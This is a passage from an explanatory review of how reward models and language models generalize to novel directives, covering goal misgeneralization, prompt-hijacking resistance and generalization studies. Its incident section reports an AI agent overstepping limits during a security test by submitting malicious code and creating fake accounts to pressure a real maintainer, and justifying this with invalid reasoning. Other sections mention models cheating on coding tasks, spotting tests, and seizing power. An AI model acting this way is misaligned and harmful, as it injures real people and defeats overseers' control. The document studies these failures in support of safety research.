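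A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. Zhou and Li compared a DPO model and a separate reward model from the Tülu 3 family, both with 8 billion parameters. The DPO model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, and the reward model ranked 62.7% correctly. If the DPO score measures only changes from the reference model, the DPO model may follow directives better than this result suggests.

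These results support the GENIES finding for ordinary reward models, though the models show some sensitivity to stated preferences. RewardAnything shows that explicit training can improve on this default. Its published example principles all describe qualities most users would welcome, such as clarity and an encouraging tone, so its high score doesn't show how it would handle a request for a wrong answer. A direct update of GENIES would involve training current models on its data and on varied principles, then comparing them on the tests designed to expose a wrong rule.

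### How new the test principles were

Each study has a different standard for what counts as new.

| Study | Relation of test directives to training |
|---|---|
| Janus | New messages by the same model, in the same four dimensions |
| RewardAnything | 50 principles set aside from the same collection of 200 |
| RLBFF | Seven principles, including at least one from training |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Principles written for each request, with none set aside |
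| GENIES | Different datasets, some of which reverse a trained habit |
| RMGAP | New prompts, but no control over what the models had trained on |

RLBFF has the clearest overlap between training and test principles. "Avoidance of repetition" appears verbatim in both its training data and PrincipleBench. The other test principles, such as "clarity of expression" and "accuracy of facts", are at least close to common training principles.

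Lee and colleagues compared the wording of their training and test messages with ROUGE-L, which measures how much text two passages share in the same order. The average score was 0.17, where 1 means identical, and they took this as evidence that the test preferences were unseen. But word overlap is a poor measure of similarity in meaning, and with so many training messages from the same four dimensions, many test messages probably meant nearly the same thing as a training message.

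RewardAnything has far fewer training principles, so any given test principle is less likely to have a close match among them. Still, 47 of the 200 principles concern style, and a random split could easily put one request for concise language in the training set and another in the test set. RewardAnything's result is best read as success on new wordings and new standards within familiar categories. Holding out a whole category, such as tone, would test whether the model could follow a new kind of principle.

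The stricter equivalence test from the small-model experiments would also work here. A test principle is new only in wording if some training principle ranks the same answers in nearly the same order.

GENIES has the most demanding shifts, since some require the reward model to prefer an answer that training would normally make it reject. But its training data contained ordinary instructions rather than varied scoring principles. It therefore measures generalization without directive-conditioned training, so its low scores don't show that such training would fail.

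### Whether better scoring reaches the answering model

Yu and colleagues used RewardAnything to train another copy of Qwen3-8B on 2,000 safety prompts. They based the reward solely on a principle that was not among the 200, which called for refusing harmful requests gently and suggesting alternatives, without refusing safe requests. The trained model wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original, and more of its necessary refusals were constructive. It also did better than a model trained with an ordinary Skywork reward model.

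In this case, the reward model applied a novel instruction well enough to be useful. The answering model was trained under only one instruction and learned one new way of responding. The experiment did not test whether it could follow a different instruction.

The answering model in RLBFF never saw the principles at all. It received a prompt and wrote several answers, and the reward model scored them under a principle attached to that prompt. Training of this kind favors the answer $y$ with the highest average score over principles,

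$$\mathbb{E}_{d}\,[\,r(d,x,y)\,].$$

If half the principles for a type of request call for brevity and half for detail, the model learns a compromise. The training can still improve general quality. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with an ordinary reward model. But the model was never trained to change its answer when the principle changed.

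To measure generalization in both the reward model and the answering model, an experiment would have to train both on many directives and withhold the same set of test directives from both. Testers could then score the reward model on the withheld directives and ask people to judge the answering model's responses to them. If the reward model ranked those responses well but the answering model still failed, the problem would lie in how the answering model generalizes. VERIF, Peng and colleagues' method, came closer to this design because its answering model saw a wide variety of constraints, but it is unknown which test directives were new to its judge.

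## Experiments in which a model learns the wrong goal

The answering model can learn the wrong goal even if the reward model scores every training answer correctly. This can happen whenever pursuing a wrong goal earns as much reward in training as pursuing the right one. Researchers first demonstrated it with agents in simple games, where they could later put the agent in situations in which the two goals called for different actions and see which one it pursued.

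### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on randomly generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. Only the coin gave a reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

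"Collect the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the data fit both goals equally well. More levels of the same kind would not have changed that. When the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end much less often, and larger shares reduced this mistake further. Small shifts in position were less effective. In a similar maze game with a piece of cheese, the agent kept heading for the cheese's usual corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

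A success rate can hide this failure. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so nearly all of the agent's success could have been accidental. The equivalent control for an instruction is to score answers from a model that never received it.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of one system can learn different wrong goals. Their training method produces both a policy and an estimate of future reward. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it ran straight on all 114 times it got there. A reward model and an answering model could also learn different wrong goals.

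A model trained on directives could learn to produce the usual format, just as the agent learned to head for the right-hand wall. If every training directive about format asks for bullet points, a model can earn full reward by always using them. Given the directive "answer in one paragraph", it would then write a fluent bulleted list.

### "What's 6?"

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced a similar failure in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Their prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the unknown values in an expression such as $j + o - 6$ and then evaluates it. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but given $6 + 2$, it output "What's 6?" before the answer.

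The prompt also contained a correct instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher instead asked at least one question before answering, a pattern that fit all ten examples.

Shah and colleagues explain that when two rules fit the training data equally well, which one the network learns depends on the network's tendencies and on chance, such as its random starting weights. Gopher asked a needless question but then gave the right answer, so its failure was not due to a lack of ability.

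### Which goal wins a tie

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the outcome of such ties is predictable. They trained small neural networks to find an object in a maze. If the object is a red cross, for example, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" both earn full reward. Twelve of the 108 agents trained on a single object, with one agent for each combination of three colours and four shapes. The other 96 trained on one object and then on a second.

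Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. The 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on, made 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

Each agent's choices were fairly consistent with one another. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This result covers 298 agents, including some that Brown and Young added later, which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It does not show that anyone could have predicted an agent's choices from its training.

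Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross had the strongest effect. There were exceptions: an agent trained on a red diamond, for example, mostly went for red things. Langosco and colleagues had instead found a preference for colour. Their agent learned to reach a yellow line, and when given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The two studies used different networks and different images, so a developer can't assume that agents will always favour the same cue.

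Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier training interfered with the later training. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross became more attracted to red and learned much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

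### Latent policy gradients

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model of training itself, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of each agent with ten hidden, or latent, numbers and works out how training would change them:

1. List the object's features. There are ten possible features (four colours and six shapes), so a red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and a 0 for everything else. Call this list $\phi$.
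2. Calculate the object's value, $v = \phi \cdot S w$. Here $w$ contains the ten latent numbers, and $S$ is a table that sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others.
3. Convert values into choices. The probability of reaching object $a$ when object $b$ is also present is $e^{v_a}/(1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b})$, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
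4. Simulate training by adjusting $w$ in 100 small steps, each of which raises the probability of reaching the training object. A bonus for uncertainty, with weight $\tau$, keeps this probability from approaching 100%. If there is a second training object, continue from the $w$ that the first one left behind.
5. Choose $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ so that the simulated choices match the real ones as closely as possible. All the agents share these 57 numbers.

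Once the 57 numbers are fitted, predicting the effect of a new training sequence takes only the first four steps. With no second object in the maze, simulated training pushes the goal's value toward $1/\tau$ and then stops. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

A simplified example shows why early goals persist and why a shared feature interferes. Suppose that training always stops at a value of 1.4, the agent learns all features equally fast, and nothing spills over.

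| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

After the first stage, a red cross already has a value of 0.70 because it is red. The second stage only has to add another 0.70, which it splits between red and cross. The cross therefore ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. The second stage does not change the diamond's value.

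The fitted table $S$ also accounts for the exception to the rule about shape. If all values start at zero, the table implies that an agent trained on a red cross puts about 67% of the value on the shape, while one trained on a red diamond puts only 44% on the shape and 56% on the colour.

Brown and Young tested the method on training sequences they had left out of the fitting. This table shows how far the predicted choices were from the real ones, so lower numbers are better.

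| Fitted on | Tested on | Latent policy gradients | Version that uses only the last goal | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences | The same sequences | 0.151 | 0.204 | 0.368 |
| Three quarters of the sequences | The remaining quarter | 0.153 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| Sequences with one goal | Sequences with two goals | 0.185 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| No unrewarded object in training | An unrewarded object in training | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

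The method's error hardly rose for new sequences of a familiar type. It rose more when the method had to predict the effect of training on two goals from agents trained on only one, but it was still about half the error of predicting equal probabilities. A version that ignored the order of the goals did nearly as well on the held-out quarter, with an error of 0.155, so the choice of goals mattered more than their order.

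When fitted to all the sequences, the method picked the more frequently chosen object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% if attempts in which the agent reached neither object are excluded. Both figures measure how well the method predicts an agent's choices from its training, whereas the 89.73% figure measures how well it predicts them from the agent's other choices.

Preference training on directives is usually a late stage of training, so the red cross example suggests a risk. If earlier training rewarded polite answers, and the winning answers under the new directives are also polite, then politeness already accounts for part of the reward, like the colour red in that example. This leaves less for the model to learn from the directive. It would learn more from the directive if the winning answers went against the earlier habit of politeness.

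This is only an analogy, because each of these agents had one fixed goal per stage and received no instruction. Brown and Young also trained one small network for each sequence, always with the same method.

### Stand-ins for a system instruction

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found similar substitutions in language models that did receive instructions. They wanted a model to treat the system message as its instruction and the user's message as material to work on. For example, if the system instruction is to classify questions as calling for a fact or an opinion, the model should classify the user's question instead of answering it. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions.

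The tests used a new instruction to check a password and reply "Access Granted" or "Access Denied". The model resisted many attempts to get around it, but it failed on some easy ones. In one case, the user asked the model to check the grammar of the sentence "Access Granted", and the model repeated the sentence. Grammar checking resembled the tasks in the training instructions. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model was recognizing instructions by their topic, so they swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The model's answers stayed largely the same.

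Adding swapped examples to the training data made this shortcut useless. The model's success rate rose from 33% to 72% at resisting one set of hijacking attempts, and from 33% to 96% at keeping its instructions secret on another set. Swapped examples serve much the same purpose as contrast pairs, since the text stays the same and only its role changes.

But the model had learned a second shortcut, which was apparently to follow whatever came first. In the training data, the main instruction was always at the start of the system message. When Wang and colleagues put a general remark such as "You are an AI assistant" in front of it, success on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Inserting blank text had a similar effect, as did changing only the position numbers that mark where each token is.

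More varied examples reduced this problem too. But Wang and colleagues warn that patching shortcuts one by one may never end, because any training set is likely to contain new ones. They prefer to strengthen the signal the model should rely on, which they did by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user's message. A developer could similarly try marking directives more distinctly in the input.

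A model can also learn to respond to suspicious wording instead of checking where an instruction comes from. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to resist users who tell it to ignore its constraints. The model then refused 99.8% of requests when the instruction to ignore constraints came from the user, as intended, but also 99.2% when it came from the system message, which has the authority to change the rules. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of requests in the user case and 74% in the system case. The fine-tuned model would have looked almost perfect in a test that put these instructions only in the user's message.

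### Alice and Bob

In these experiments, the researchers discovered the wrong goal after training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, instead built the possible goals into a language model beforehand, so that they could watch reinforcement learning select one. They treat the model as a mixture of several policies:

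$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x).$$

For each prompt $x$, the model in effect picks policy $i$ with probability $w_i$ and then answers as that policy would. In the idealized version, training leaves the policies alone and changes only the weights $w_i$. Each weight depends on an underlying score $\eta_i$, with $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and reinforcement learning changes the score at the rate

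$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the policy's average reward on the training prompts and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture.

By their Proposition 2.1, if the policies' rewards are not all equal, the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one shrinks to zero. If several policies tie for best, any initial difference between their weights grows. What a policy does on prompts outside the training set doesn't affect the weights, because $r_i$ doesn't include those prompts.

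Barzdukas and colleagues prefixed 375 multiple-choice science questions with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They wrote answers for two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the policy's name, which shows which policy the model is following. After supervised training on equal numbers of answers from each policy, a small Gemma model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

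They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions with label A and rewarded correct answers, whatever name the model gave. The model soon answered as Alice every time. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model still had the knowledge to answer them. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

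The pattern held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also held when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels, and largely held when the policies differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. In a larger version of the experiment with six labels and 20 policies, training on three of the labels cut accuracy on the other three to zero.

Another version used years as labels. Each of three policies answered questions up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The 2024 policy was dominant at the start. Training on questions from 2025 made the 2025 policy dominant, and further training on questions from 2026 made the 2026 policy dominant. Each round fixed the year it covered, but accuracy on questions from 2027 was zero throughout. Similarly, a developer who adds each failed directive to the training set could fix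 those directives every round and still have a model that fails on the next new one.

### What the built-in failure can show

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately trained this failure into the model. The supervised data taught it to refuse under one label or the other, and they say they don't expect such examples to closely resemble natural failures. The experiment therefore doesn't indicate how often ordinary training creates policies like Alice. It does show that if a model contains such policies, its scores can rise on the training prompts while collapsing elsewhere.

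The mixtures also left out the policy a developer would want, one that answers under both labels. Suppose it were added as a third policy, Carol. If a correct answer earns 1 and a refusal earns 0, the formula for $\dot{\eta}_i$ gives the initial effect of training on each policy's score.

| Policy | Starting weight | Training on label A only | Training on both labels equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | +0.100 | −0.075 |
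| Bob | 0.2 | −0.160 | −0.030 |
| Carol | 0.3 | +0.060 | +0.105 |

Under label A, Alice and Carol both answer perfectly, and Alice's lead grows because she started with more weight. When training covers both labels, only Carol's score goes up. Training can favor the desirable policy only if that policy is already present and the training prompts include cases where it does better than competing policies.

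With directives, the topic could replace the label. If all the training directives come with programming questions, a policy that follows directives only on programming questions earns as much as one that always follows them. Signs that the model is being tested could play the same role. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second International AI Safety Report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. If all the rewarded prompts look like tests, a policy that follows directives only in tests would earn full reward.

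### Training on the cases that separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure by moving the coin, but this requires knowing which cue to break. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a way to find the informative cases automatically. The regret of a policy in a given situation is the best score anyone could achieve there minus the policy's own score. Ordinary training aims for a high average score over a fixed set of situations. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the situations:

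$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi; \Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the adversary's mix of situations and $G$ is the expected regret.

Suppose only 1% of the training cases distinguish "follow the directive" from "use bullet points", and a model that always uses bullet points scores 0 instead of 1 on those cases. Its average score is then only 0.01 below the best possible. Training is never perfect, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, it could produce this model. If an adversary chose the cases, it would always pick the ones that distinguish the two goals, and the model's regret would be 1.

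The paper's two theorems generalize this example. By Theorem 1, if the share of separating cases is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, then some policy that pursues the wrong goal counts as approximately optimal, though training won't necessarily find that policy. By Theorem 2, every policy within a given tolerance of the minimax-regret optimum is also within that tolerance of the best possible score in deployment, provided the adversary could have chosen the situations that arise there.

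The researchers kept a list of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained on those. A more advanced method also made small random edits to the levels on the list. They tested both methods in three maze games, including one with cheese that was usually in the corner, and varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

To learn the right goal, ordinary training needed the two goals to differ in about 10% of levels in two of the games, and in about 1% in the third. These results, along with the large difference that 2% made in CoinRun, suggest that no single percentage is safe. In the cheese game, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The editing method worked in all three games at every share above zero, provided it was given the best possible score for each level.

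When the best possible score was unknown, the method estimated it as the highest score the agent had reached so far. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the agent seldom did well on the separating levels by chance, so the estimate was too low and these levels seemed to offer little room for improvement. The editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

Applying this to directives would require three things. First, the training set must contain cases that separate the goals, or allow someone to generate them, since replaying old cases can't help if none of them do. Second, the reward must be correct in those cases. An ordinary reward model may get them wrong, since GENIES found that such models often fail when an instruction conflicts with the normal answer. Third, there must be a reasonable estimate of the best achievable score, because picking the lowest-scoring directives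 instead would waste effort on impossible ones, such as "cite a source for every claim" in a short story.

### Scoring progress against the instruction

In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) tried another remedy on CoinRun agents that received their goal in words. The agents read the instruction "The goal is to collect the coin" and learned by imitating expert players, who always found the coin at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, an agent that read this instruction often still went to the end of the level. The instruction had never changed in training, as with the models that Lin and colleagues trained on fixed prompts.

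Their method turns the instruction into a score that changes as the agent moves:

1. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, rates how well each frame of an expert's game matches the instruction.
2. For each moment in the game, a program adds up the ratings from then until the end. This total is the return.
3. The agent learns to predict the expert's next action from the recent frames and the return.
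4. In a new game, the user asks for a high return. After each frame, the program subtracts that frame's rating from the target.

The instruction affects the agent only through the ratings. If the ratings rise near a coin regardless of where the coin is, they can guide the agent to places where no expert went. Kim and colleagues also tried fine-tuning CLIP on the expert games to make its ratings smoother and less sensitive to the background.

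| Test | Comparison agent | With CLIP | With fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a blue gem after training on a yellow coin | 64.0% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Find a red diagonal line among three objects after training on a yellow one | 21.2% | 33.3% | 38.4% |
| Lift a cup from an unfamiliar part of a table | 20.4% | About the same | 50.9% |

The first two tests used new instructions, and their scores are percentages of an expert's success rate. The gains are real but leave a lot of room for improvement. In the second test, an agent that picked one of the three objects at random would be right about a third of the time, so 38.4% is weak evidence that the agent was following the instruction. In the cup test, the comparison agent received no instruction, so the gain can't be due solely to better use of the text.

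This method needs no training games that separate the two goals, but it does need expert demonstrations and a scorer that applies the instruction correctly in new situations. CLIP got some of that ability from its earlier training on a huge range of images. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a smaller model trained from scratch on the expert games, the score on CoinRun levels with moved coins fell from 72.4% to 62.5%.

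For a language model, a principle-following reward model could take CLIP's place by rating drafts against the directive as the model writes. This would help only if the reward model had not learned the same wrong goal. If it also gave high scores to bullet points regardless of the directive, asking for a higher score would produce more bullet points.

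## Evidence from frontier laboratories and released models

Researchers who train their own models know which goals or directives they left out, but people who test a released model usually don't, because developers rarely publish their full training data. Suppose a model follows 40 of the 50 directives in a new test, including 27 of the 30 that resemble directives from its training. It then follows only 13 of the 20 novel directives, or 65%, but an outsider sees only the overall success rate of 80%.

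Public benchmarks become harder to interpret over time. The constraints in IFBench were new in 2025, but any developer can now train on them, as many did on those in IFEval, so a later model may score high because it was trained on them. Testers can write new instructions each time, but they still can't tell whether the training data had similar ones.

A released model has gone through several stages of training, and its scores don't show which stage taught it to follow a directive. The developer can find out by training models that differ in only one respect. OpenAI did this in two studies published in 2026. Both measured how far a standard of behaviour generalizes beyond the training examples, though neither varied a written directive during training.

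### Training on health and testing on code

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, tests whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves it in others. It uses 15 traits, such as truthfulness and fairness, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. For each example, a language model wrote a difficult conversation around one trait and one domain, along with criteria for a good reply. In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, but the change would require a software update while most of the robots are working. A good reply looks for a safer workaround or updates a few idle robots first.

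The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computation. The first was trained only on OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data, and the second on the same mix with 5% replaced by the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was significant on 3.

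In a stricter test, the special 5% contained only health conversations, and the evaluations were unrelated to health. Higher scores are better in this table.

| Evaluation | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's own goals and behaviour | 0.940 | 0.983 |
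| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

All but the last of these gains are significant. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, and the average change was 11.3 points. The published error bars cover variation among test samples, not variation between repeated training runs.

The rewards mattered more than the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues' original rewards improved scores on 7 of 10 representative evaluations. When they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead, none of the 10 improved significantly. Rewarding a model for doing what the user asks apparently doesn't teach it standards the user leaves unstated.

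The researchers also checked whether the model had simply become more cautious. On the alignment evaluations, it refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But among requests that both models answered, the new model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Another possibility is that the model learned to recognize tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used real conversations with users, which are harder to identify as tests. The new model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average. The average gain on the other 37 must then have been about 11.5 points. The larger gain on artificial tests could mean that recognizing them helped, or just that those tests had more room for improvement.

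It is also debatable how new the tests were. Avoiding cheating on a coding task and avoiding false medical claims may both depend on a general tendency to be honest, even though the tasks look nothing alike. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and consider it part of their hypothesis. The results are therefore encouraging for novel directives that draw on a trait the model already has, such as "admit what you don't know", but they give little reason to expect success with an arbitrary rule like "answer in one paragraph".

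### Directives to give bad advice

In one part of the study, the researchers did use written instructions, but only after training, when they put a persona description before each conversation. One harmful persona gave inaccurate and overconfident medical advice, another gave improper replies about mental health, and a helpful one gave careful medical advice. The table shows average answer quality on five health evaluations.

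| Persona | Standard training | Training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Harmful mental health | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical | 0.483 | 0.548 |

Both models improved by about 0.09 under the helpful persona. Under the harmful personas, the standard model's answers worsened much more than the trained model's. The training had made the model less responsive to harmful instructions but not to helpful ones.

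A developer would welcome this result, but it makes directive-following harder to measure, because the safer model would score lower on a test that counted obedience to every persona. It is also unclear whether the resistance extends to directives such as "Be rude", which reverse a trained habit without doing much harm, because the study tested none. On a general instruction-following benchmark, the two models scored 0.164 and 0.176, a difference that could easily be chance.

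### Stories about well-behaved AI

The other study, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, tried to influence behaviour earlier, in the midtraining stage between initial training on general text and reinforcement learning. It used artificial documents, such as news articles and film plots, about fictional AI systems that face a temptation. One model trained on 230,000 documents in which the AI behaves well, another trained on the same number in which it behaves badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, but received no safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

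The researchers tested the models in three settings that differed in how closely they resembled the stories. The first test used multiple-choice questions about similar fictional dilemmas. As expected, the model trained on good behaviour did best and the one trained on bad behaviour did worst. The gap was smaller on questions taken from a textbook.

The two story-trained models scored about the same on five of the seven chat evaluations in the second group. The model trained on stories of good behaviour was less likely to blackmail, but the one trained on stories of bad behaviour scored better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained without stories on every evaluation. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may matter more than how the AI in the story behaves.

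In the third group, the models had to act, for example by attempting coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The multiple-choice questions alone would have suggested that the stories worked. The same could happen with directives if a developer trains a model on descriptions of how an assistant follows them and then tests it with questions about those descriptions.

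### Why the two studies may disagree

Training on the health conversations changed how a model handled code, while training on the stories changed little beyond answers to questions about similar stories. One likely reason is that the first model was rewarded for its own replies, but the second only learned to predict text about what other systems did. The control experiment fits this explanation, since the benefit disappeared when the same conversations were used with helpfulness rewards.

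The stories also came before the reinforcement learning, whereas the beneficial conversations were part of it. OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the stories did. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, early goals persisted through later training, but those agents had earned rewards for them.

The two studies also differ in how closely a given test resembles their training data. The midtraining study's benchmark on human well-being covers 12 domains and grades replies by written criteria, which makes it unlike the stories but much like the conversations that Jagadeesh and colleagues used for training. The 340 million tokens of stories may also have been too few, as OpenAI acknowledges. To separate these explanations, a developer could train one model on the stories during reinforcement learning and another on the graded conversations before reinforcement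 learning.

### An attack during a security test

Most evaluations of this kind cover a single reply or a short task. A model's behaviour during a long task can be quite different from its answers to questions, as an incident in July 2026 illustrates.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could break into computer systems by having them retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs.

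In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim by tampering with software it relies on. The model submitted malicious code to a public project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm. It is uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

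The set-up contributed to the behaviour in two ways. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had configured the tasks incorrectly, which left no apparent solution and pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. The testers also hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access. AISI explained that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. The model failed to infer a limit that its testers had taken for granted, but it didn't break a written instruction on this point.

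### Sixteen facts and one prohibition

AISI then investigated what would have stopped the attack. In the full report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used a feature of long tasks called compaction, in which a summary of the work so far replaces the full record. The experiment had three steps:

1. Stop the original run just before the model submits the malicious code, and generate the summary.
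2. Add up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating for example that the maintainer is a real person unconnected with the test.
3. Either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, or ask it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

A simulator with no internet access produced the results of all the model's actions, so nobody was at risk.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

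The facts made no visible difference to the attack rate, but adding an explicit prohibition stopped most attacks. When asked, the model drew the right conclusion from the facts, but it didn't act on that conclusion during the task. This is good evidence that written directives can matter even when a model already has the relevant information.

The prohibition was still far from reliable. With only 25 samples, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Developers would also normally put such a rule in the system message or the user's request, where it might have more weight than in a summary. The researchers acknowledge this but are still concerned that the model sometimes ignored the rule.

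Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They can't confirm this without details of the training. If they are right, asking a model how it would apply a novel directive is a poor substitute for giving it the directive and a task to carry out.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer wasn't real, and its arguments were often bad. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. In many other attacks, the models tested never mentioned harm to real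 people. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack.

### What one case can support

The incident shows that a capable model with alignment training can do this, but we can't infer from it how often this would happen in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and most tasks have a solution. The follow-up also began after the model had committed to a plan, so the same 16 facts might have had more effect at the start.

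The problem extends beyond one model. Six of the seven models in the follow-up, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they said it would cause harm. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. AISI also built 100 other simulated scenarios, in which models besides Mythos 5 attempted similar attacks.

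The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. It mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which the researchers believe explains part of the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. As models get better at telling tests from real use, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

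### Directives too dangerous to rehearse

AISI could replay its incident safely because it could use a simulator in place of the internet. But some directives apply to situations that are too dangerous to test for real. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could seize power from humanity with some chance of success. If the AI makes the wrong choice, its developers can't retrain it and try again, so its good behaviour on safe inputs has to carry over to dangerous ones the first time.

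In a 2025 talk, he divided the problem into four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking this obedience to mislead its developers.
3. Learn enough about how AI systems generalize to be justifiably confident that the obedience will extend to dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

In the essay the talk is based on, Carlsmith describes the steps as a way to break the problem down, not as a detailed plan. He considers the second step the hardest and the fourth comparatively easy.

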